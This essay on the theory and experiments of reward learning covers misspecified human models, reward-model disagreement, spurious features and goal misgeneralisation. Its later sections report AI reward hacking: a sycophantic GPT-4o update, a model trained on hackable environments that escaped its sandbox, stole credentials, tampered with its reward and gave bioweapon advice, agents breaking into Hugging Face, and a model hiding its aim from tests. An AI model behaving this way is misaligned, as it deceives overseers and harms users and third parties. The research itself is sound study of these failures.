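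The vacuum example shows why. This time the person's discount factor is 0.89, very close to the assumed 0.9, so turning right is worth 8.9. The observer does not know the reward for crossing the passage, which is really 0. A reward of −441.1 for the passage and 500 for the room fits exactly, since −441.1 + 0.9 × 500 = 8.9. But with the person's own discount factor, the same rewards make turning right worth only −441.1 + 0.89 × 500 = 3.9, so the robot should apparently turn left.

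An error of 0.01 in the discount factor matters this much only because the rewards run into the hundreds. If the observer knew that every reward was between -20 and 20, turning right would be worth at least 8.7 and the advice would not change. Skalse and Abate mention limits on the possible rewards as one way around their results, but warn that the true reward has to satisfy the limits too. They also leave open whether their theorem extends to hyperbolic discounting, although psychologists think hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

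### A person who faces different odds

An error in the transition probabilities works in a similar way. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where the command "right" moves the robot straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each a third of the time. The other commands slip in the same way. The following numbers fit their description:

| Movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
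|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, "right" earns 1 on average under both reward functions, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0, so a person behaves the same way under either. Suppose the second function is the true one, but the observer thinks the floor has a good grip. The observer concludes that the person likes moving straight right. A robot that acts on this conclusion on a floor with a good grip will keep moving straight right, although the person dislikes it.

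The observer could make this mistake even after judging the floor correctly, because the person's choice depends on the odds they had in mind. Someone who believes a slippery floor is safe will act as though it were. The observer can also be wrong about which options the person thinks they have. If the person steering the vacuum has never heard of the large room, turning left is not evidence that they prefer the small one. Rachel Freedman and co-authors found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

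### Small errors in the observed behaviour

An observer may have the right discount factor and odds and still be slightly wrong about how often people take each action. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates such errors exactly when very different reward functions always lead to noticeably different behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models do not meet this condition. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ chooses one room 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the other and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference.

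Someone who barely cares which room gets cleaned loses little from this, and Skalse and Abate do not find the example very worrying. But they prove that requiring rewards to be large does not remove the problem, since a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out through shaping and don't affect behaviour. It is more promising to assume a minimum size for the part of the reward that does affect behaviour, so that people care noticeably about what they are doing, because the theorem does not apply in that case.

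All these negative results concern the worst case, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions, however bizarre, is enough to make a model fail. Skalse and Abate suggest asking instead how likely a large error is, given which rewards people probably have and which ones the algorithm tends to pick.

### When better models guarantee better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward function by parameters $\theta$, such as the location of a goal, and fit these by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the human model by $D$, the KL divergence between what people do and what the model predicts they would do given the true reward.

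Hong and colleagues begin with a bad case in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the data contain one choice, close to 1. Under the model, people who choose high numbers have a $\theta$ near 1, so the algorithm infers a $\theta$ near 1. But the person's true $\theta$ is near 0, and they also hugely overvalue a tiny interval around the number they chose. The interval can be so narrow that $D$ is almost zero, even though the inferred $\theta$ is as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any dataset with continuous actions, but they consider it unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

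Their positive result requires strong log-concavity, a condition on how the probability of an action changes with $\theta$. Roughly, the average loss $L(\theta)$ has to be bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere. With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let $\theta^*$ be the truth and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, which sits at the bottom of the bowl. Then

$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ L(\theta^*)-L(\tilde\theta)\ \le\ D$$

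The first inequality follows from the curvature. The second holds because the loss at $\theta^*$ exceeds that of a perfect description of people's behaviour by exactly $D$, and no estimate can have a lower loss than that description. The squared error in the reward is therefore at most $2D/c$, so it must shrink as the human model improves.

For example, let $\theta$ be the difference in reward between two options, whose true value is 1. The logistic curve predicts that people will choose the better option 73% of the time, but they choose it 68% of the time. $D$ is then 0.0064, and the curvature between the truth and the estimate is about 0.197. The formula limits the error in $\theta$ to 0.26, and the actual error is 0.25. If the true difference were 5, the curvature would be at most 0.0066, and the limit on the squared error would be about 30 times higher for the same $D$. As in the theorems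 for comparisons, a small modelling error can cause a large error in $\theta$ when choices are nearly unanimous.

The condition can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The loss then has more than one low point, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

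Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases behave like the bad case or the good one. They used three 8-by-4 grids, in which a goal was worth 3 and a nearer stopping point was worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction, and some squares contained lava. The algorithm inferred the goal's value by comparing 64 possible values between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction, while others undervalued future rewards.

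The second game was Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer which of 32 possible horizontal positions the pad was in, using datasets of 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power, and others had not finished learning to fly. In both games, the error in the inferred reward was small when the error in the human model was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the model's error increased.

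Finally, they recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who took them for expert pilots might conclude that the landing pad was where they crashed. The researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot to the network trained on the real players. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and no small modelling error led to a badly wrong one.

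These results are encouraging, but every experiment had only one unknown number to infer. Potential shaping and redistribution need many adjustable rewards, so the errors that Skalse and Abate describe could not occur. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, and they treat uniqueness as a separate question from misspecification. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that reward functions with similar parameters need not rank policies similarly.

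The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible. Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence $D$ grows at most linearly with an error in the discount factor. This does not contradict the claim that no such error is small enough, because an observer who knows the form of the reward and lacks only one number cannot infer rewards of −441.1 and 500. How much a modelling error matters depends partly on how flexible the reward function is, and engineers usually make it very flexible by using a neural network.

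The human experiment was also easier than real life in one respect. The researchers already had an imitation of the players, so they could move the assumed model directly towards the correct one by mixing that imitation in. A real engineer might correct one bias but leave another that had been partly offsetting it.

### How people judge clips

Errors in the behavioural model also affect comparisons. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the larger total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this and give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car starts out heading for a wall but escapes with a scrape.

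They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, here meaning how much its actions lose compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total reward obtainable from state $s$. If actions have no random consequences, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ that goes from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

Suppose a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 1:

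| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best total possible from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Best total possible from the end | −50 | 0 |
| Regret | 50 | 0 |

The usual model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the clip that is about to end in a crash, while the regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the escape.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants learned a delivery game on a grid and then compared clips from it. The game gave +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for running into a sheep, −1 for each step on ordinary road, −2 for each step on brick, +1 for a coin and −1 for a roadblock. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model, and policies trained on the rewards inferred with it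 performed better.

The game favoured the regret model in one way, because judging by regret requires knowing good play from bad, and the participants had learned the rules well enough to do so. The game also had no randomness, so the study does not show how people treat luck. If a lottery ticket wins, a person who judges by results will approve of buying it, while a person who judges by regret will still call it a bad purchase. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the question is presented in the interface. If so, engineers could also reduce misspecification by teaching people to answer as the model assumes.

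### When the wrong comparison model is harmless

An engineer who uses the usual model on people who judge by regret may still get a usable reward. Without discounting, the negative regret of one step is

$$r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

This is the true reward after potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. So with enough data, a learner that wrongly assumes people add up rewards will recover a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping does not change how policies rank in the same environment, so the mistake is harmless so far.

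However, comparing clips of equal length still cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. With both simulated and human preferences, the usual model did catastrophically badly in grid tasks that can end early unless Knox and colleagues corrected for this. The shaping may also stop cancelling out in a new environment.

The learner would also go wrong if people judged each clip by the long-run value of its situations without subtracting the value of the starting point. It would act like the prospector who digs every day and never collects the gold. Two plausible ways of looking ahead can therefore have very different consequences when an engineer wrongly assumes that people are adding up rewards.

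The regret and summed-reward models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the choice between the models matters more for robots, games and long conversations.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Both comparison models assume that people know what happened in each clip. Suppose the robot vacuum breaks something on half its runs. A run is worth 10 if nothing breaks and 2 if something does. The robot can also push the broken pieces under the sofa, which lowers the run's value to 1 because someone has to find them later. The person judges each run from a photograph of the floor.

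If the person takes a tidy floor to mean that nothing broke, a robot that always hides the pieces appears to earn 10 per run, but its true average is 5.5. A robot that leaves them in view both earns and appears to earn 6. A learner that assumes the person saw everything will conclude that people like having pieces under the sofa, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make it more confident in that conclusion. The robot might also waste effort by cleaning where the camera can see instead of where the dirt is.

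Engineers could put the person's beliefs into the behavioural model. Suppose the person suspects that one tidy photograph in ten hides a breakage. A tidy photograph then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 to them. If $u$ is the value of an unbroken run and $h$ the value of a hidden breakage, the learner can infer only that

$$0.9u+0.1h=9.1$$

The true values, 10 and 1, satisfy this equation. So do $u=9$ and $h=10$, which would make a hidden breakage better than no breakage. Even an exactly correct model of the person's beliefs can't determine whether a hidden breakage is worse than none, because the person never knowingly compared a hidden breakage with anything else. The person could supply the missing information by looking under the sofa after some runs and judging those runs again.

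### Learning how people behave

Researchers have tried to reduce misspecification by building known biases into the model. Skalse and Abate mention work by Owain Evans and co-authors on people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically, and by Sumeet Singh and co-authors on people who are cautious about risk. In 2021 Lawrence Chan and co-authors simulated many biases from psychology and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a better model reduces them. According to Hong and colleagues, Chan's team also found that an irrational demonstrator whose bias is known can be more informative than a perfect one. This fits the finding that mistakes reveal how much people care about an outcome.

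Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and co-authors tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm must start from an assumption about rationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. One version of their algorithm, for example, began with a noisily rational planner and adapted it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

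More recent work tends to replace one part of the assumption at a time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, for example, models demonstrators who are still learning. An error in the assumed form of the reward can matter too. In Rawat's simulation of job seekers, the model that ignored amenities never caught up with the correct one. The loss was not catastrophic, but the rest of the model was correct.

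### The comparison with ordinary statistics

Statisticians have studied misspecified models, in which no parameter setting is exactly right, for decades. Maximum likelihood then normally approaches the setting that predicts the data best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast convergence rates for inverse reinforcement learning also cover this case. A programmer building a spam filter needs only the best predictions the model can make.

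In reward learning, the engineer wants the reward behind the predictions. A flexible reward function can compensate for an error in the behavioural model and still fit the data perfectly, as the reward of 8.89 did for the impatient person. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, and researchers learn more from a bad one. Manu Orsini and co-authors, for example, found differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. Restricting the reward function, or giving people tasks with different delays and odds, makes such misfits easier to find.

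The same difficulty arises outside reward learning, whenever someone infers hidden causes from their effects. Hong and colleagues cite Houman Owhadi and co-authors, who showed in 2015 that two similar statistical models can lead to opposite conclusions. They also cite Björn Sprungk, who showed in 2020 that such inference is stable if the distance between models is measured differently. These findings support the view that existing theory has the right tools, but a theory of reward learning would still have to specify which errors people actually make and how much regret those errors cause once a machine optimises the learned reward.

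### Testing whether the errors are tolerable

A better experiment would combine the strengths of the studies by Hong and by Knox and their colleagues. Researchers would pay people according to a known rule in a game with delays, chance and hidden information, so the target reward would be known and the biases would be real. They would then fit a neural-network reward model under several behavioural models, train a policy on each result, and score the policies with the payment rule. They would do this in the original game and in versions with different delays and odds. When judges compared clips, half would see each clip in full and half would see only part of it.

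The errors would be tolerable if regret fell steadily as the behavioural model improved, and if it stayed low in the altered games for models that engineers could realistically build. If a model predicted people's choices well but still produced bad policies in the altered games, engineers could not rely on predictive tests to choose a behavioural model.

The most useful mathematical result would extend the bound of Hong and colleagues to flexible reward functions, and would bound regret instead of the error in the parameters. It would probably have to assume that rewards are limited in size and that people care at least a minimum amount about the outcome. Engineers would also have to be able to estimate its constants from data, because a linear bound with a very large slope would still allow a small error in the model of human behaviour to cause large regret.

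Even a successful experiment would cover only games in which the payment rule defines what people want. Outside such games, people may disagree with their own choices, like the man with the alarm clock, and researchers would have to decide which choices reflect what a person wants before they could score anything.

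## Do these results hold for language models, and do they make AI safer?

Most theorems about reward learning concern environments small enough to list in a table, unlimited data, or the worst case. None of these describes language models well. A language model can write more answers than anyone could list, and people have compared only a few of them. Training also favours fairly simple functions, so it might never return the disastrous reward functions that the theorems construct.

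Skalse has also heard the objection that reinforcement learning is outdated now that language models exist. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he replies that "reinforcement learning" refers to both a kind of problem and a family of algorithms. His theory is about the kind of problem, which includes almost any task that involves a sequence of decisions. This answers the objection, but only experiments can show which reward functions neural networks learn.

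Some evidence favours the sceptics. Beigi and colleagues reconstructed a reward from a language model's answers before and after RLHF, then trained new policies on it. These policies won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original. The researchers argue that recovering the exact reward function is unnecessary. The theory also predicts little harm in this case, because the ambiguity that remains for single answers is mostly a constant for each prompt. It predicts more trouble when a policy moves away from the data.

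### Equal on the test, different in use

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with small language models. They trained five copies of a model called T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. From each copy they made five reward models, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 for each task and model size.

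On held-out comparisons, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest version averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different copies scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since several summaries may be about equally good. More worryingly, reward models built on other copies gave a model's top-ranked summary much lower scores than that model did. Policy training increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. The disagreement remained with larger reward models, up to 3 billion parameters.

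An obvious remedy is to combine several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores differ. But training leaves an ambiguity in each model, because a constant can be added to all its scores for one prompt. This is harmless when a model is used alone. When models are combined and each has its own large constant, the median score comes from whichever model has the middle constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each model to keep the sum of its two scores for each pair of answers close to zero. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had already argued that whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used.

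Groups of five reward models did better than single models, especially when the five came from different copies of T5, but they still failed when all five made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused stock formats.

*R-Align* gives a more recent example, with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The other policy's average score on general tasks, science, code and instruction following collapsed.

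The reward did rise in this case, which fits poorly with Razin and colleagues' explanation for some failures, that the scores are too close together to train on. Part of the difference may be that Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model from a different family from the policy can do badly in policy training despite a high benchmark score.

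### Learning the wrong features

A reward model can fit its data by relying on a feature that is only correlated with good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated robot tasks (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, so the data contained no human errors.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
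|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached from in front of the face. From there, a reward for reducing the distance to the mouth and a reward for moving towards the back of the head both favour bringing the spoon closer. They differ only once the spoon has passed the mouth. The reward model had learned something like the second, so it gave even higher scores for moving the spoon behind the person's head. Over a whole run, it gave the bad policy a total of 277 and the good one 124, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

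A few comparisons that included spoons behind the head could have corrected this error. The ambiguity came from gaps in the data, not from changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, that even unlimited data may fail to detect. The theoretical results on coverage therefore describe this failure best. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the policy and slightly improved test accuracy, so the data already contained some evidence against the wrong features.

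The 2026 paper *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports a similar pattern for language models. The researchers trained four kinds of reward models on comparisons of mathematical solutions, then trained a policy on each. Nobody had to judge the results because the problems have known answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar problem sets | Policy's correct answers, familiar sets | Accuracy, other problem sets | Policy's correct answers, other sets |
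|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| The paper's own method | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

On the other problem sets, the standard model and InfoRM differed by half a point in accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed by 33 points. During training, InfoRM's scores rose while its policy's share of correct answers fell. The researchers were comparing their own method with rivals, so the table is better evidence that such gaps occur than that InfoRM is generally bad.

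They also planted a misleading cue in chatbot data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained new reward models on the result. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The planted cue lowered the standard model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%. It lowered the accuracy of the new method, which tries to separate features that matter from those that do not, from 72.3% to 70.6%. This shows that reward models will use such a cue when it is in their training data, but not how common equally strong cues are in real data.

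Another way to look for wrong features is to read the reasons that some reward models give for their verdicts. In an example from *R-Align*, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. It correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer uses bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

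Training Qwen3-14B further on correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also its share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. When the researchers rewarded correct verdicts only if the reasons were also sound, that share fell to 29%. The policy trained with that reward model averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the version trained on verdicts alone and 53.9 before this training.

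More capable models gave unsound reasons less often. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the share on the same benchmark was 12%. Better language models may therefore reduce this problem without any new theory. However, the reasons a model writes down may not have determined its verdict. The measure also depends on another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them.

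### Ordinary classifiers have the same problem

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already found this kind of divergence in supervised learning (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

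D'Amour and colleagues found similar divergence in medical software. Ten networks that looked for diabetic eye disease did about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Eisenstein and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, used the same concept to explain the differences among their reward models.

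This weakens the claim that reward learning is a separate subject, because unlimited data from the usual source also fails to determine how a spam filter or an eye scanner will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Reward learning still differs in that a policy moves towards answers that its reward model overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues saw disagreement between reward models grow during policy training, as this would predict, but they did not test whether an equally large change in the answers, unrelated to the reward model, would increase disagreement as much.

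D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model fits the data better by using the wrong feature. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A classifier trained on photographs of these lesions predicts best if it uses the ink, and more photographs of the same kind will not change that. Human ratings can mislead a learner in the same way.

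### Reward hacking in current systems

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

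OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The users' ratings were genuine, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still have rewarded flattery. The mistake was a form of misspecification, because OpenAI treated approval as a measure of what was good for users. OpenAI did not say whether it had fitted a reward model to the ratings or used them in another way.

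Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model hacks its rewards throughout training (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). They trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from real training that they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent hacking.

The model learned to cheat in those environments, and then behaved badly elsewhere. In simulated cybersecurity tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The model the researchers started from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

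One of the simulations copied a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained another company's model and deliberately left the hackable environments in.

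When a test contained no obvious grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. This behavior resembles what OpenAI's alignment blog calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. It is also close to the behavior of the "reward optimizer" in Turner's essay. Theorems about the whole reward function become more relevant as models behave more like reward optimizers.

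These results do not show that learned rewards are the main cause, because the published summary does not separate environments with learned rewards from those in which a program checked the work. A clearer case involving a learned reward is a Llama model that researchers trained to exploit a reward model's biases. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, the model pursued the same aim in new situations and hid it from automated tests. Because the researchers set out to produce this aim, the result is weak evidence of how often it would arise by accident.

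Reward hacking is not inevitable either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to induce it through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, mainly with open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits. Larger models with much more training may find exploits that these models missed.

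If the reward comes from a faulty checking program, theorems about inferring rewards from people do not apply, but theorems about the regret from optimising a slightly wrong reward still do. These hold whether a person wrote the reward or a network learned it.

### What a guarantee would add

For rare failures, arithmetic supports Skalse's view that testing is not enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million trials that resemble real use, all without a failure. Tests can also miss bad behavior. The model trained by Qi and colleagues looked fine in ordinary alignment tests but misbehaved when it detected a way to satisfy a grader.

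A theorem can cover every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. But suppose a theorem bounds regret at 0.01 if people follow a particular behavioural model, and an engineer is 90% sure that they do. Even a rigorous proof then justifies only 90% confidence in the bound. The bound may also be too loose to be useful, like the bound on regret from the EPIC distance.

Engineers can check some assumptions more easily than others. They can estimate how well the comparisons cover a policy's answers, because they can compute how likely the policy and the starting model are to give each answer. Checking how people's choices relate to what they want is much harder. A guarantee therefore replaces some testing of the AI system with testing of claims about people. This is worthwhile if engineers can establish those claims more reliably than they can establish the system's safety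 directly. Nobody has yet shown this for a large language model.

Negative theorems depend less on an accurate account of people, because one counterexample is enough to prove that a kind of evidence can mislead. Engineers can act on such a result immediately, for example by collecting demonstrations in more than one environment, or by no longer treating accuracy on held-out comparisons as proof that a reward is safe to optimise.

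### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Even a perfect reward does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue it. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains capable in new situations but acts as though it had a different goal. This is a failure of inner alignment, which Skalse's agenda does not cover. Tien and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from their own robots' failures, in which the learned reward was wrong.

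In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse goal misgeneralization using the example of a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner earns an average of at least 0.999, almost the maximum of 1. Training that stops within 0.001 of the maximum can therefore produce this mouse, even though the reward was correct in every maze. If the cheese is always somewhere else after training, the mouse may never find it.

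Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the largest expected regret instead of maximising the average reward. Regret is how far the mouse falls short of the best possible result, and an adversary picks the training mazes where it is largest. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret can be 1. The researchers prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result by this standard has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture of the mazes that the adversary could have chosen.

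The researchers compared the two approaches in three small grid worlds. In two of them, ordinary training learned the right goal only when about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The best regret-based method worked with as few as one in 100,000, but it used the exact value of the best possible score for each maze, which engineers would rarely know. When the researchers estimated that score instead, the method did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated world.

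The guarantee also holds only if the reward is right in the rare mazes the adversary picks, where a learned reward is least reliable. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 1 for a dead end in one unusual maze and 0 for the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese then appears to have a regret of 1. The adversary will keep returning to this maze until the mouse learns to prefer the dead end, so a method that protects against learning the wrong goal can amplify an error in the reward. Engineers who train on learned rewards would need to solve both problems together.

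### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To find out whether optimisation creates a special problem, researchers could repeat Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with current language models and add a control. They would train about 25 reward models on the same comparisons and measure how much the models disagree about a trained policy's answers. Then they would measure disagreement about an unrelated language model's answers, selecting answers that are just as improbable under the starting model. If the reward models disagreed about as much on both sets, the existing theory of distribution shift would probably be enough. If they disagreed much more on the trained policy's answers, optimising for high scores would need its own theory.

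A second experiment would test whether the theory predicts failures better than simple measures do. Before any policies are trained, one team would use coverage and reward distances to predict which reward models will produce bad policies. Another team would make the same prediction using simple measures, such as the share of verdicts with unsound reasons. The researchers would then train the policies on mathematical problems with known answers. If the theory did no better than the simple measures, developers would have little reason to use it for choosing reward models.

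Researchers could also extend the maze experiments by training some agents on the true reward and others on a learned reward model, using both ordinary and regret-based training for each. This would show how many failures come from a wrong reward, how many from a wrong goal, and whether regret-based training makes errors in the reward worse.

Finally, researchers could repeat Qi and colleagues' experiment with two copies of the same model. They would train one copy on reward models with known flaws and the other on checking programs with known flaws, adjusting the tasks until both copies hacked their rewards equally often. They would then run both copies through the simulated cybersecurity tests. If only the copy trained on checking programs attacked other systems, better reward learning would do little to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If both did, errors in learned rewards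 would deserve as much attention as errors in hand-written ones.
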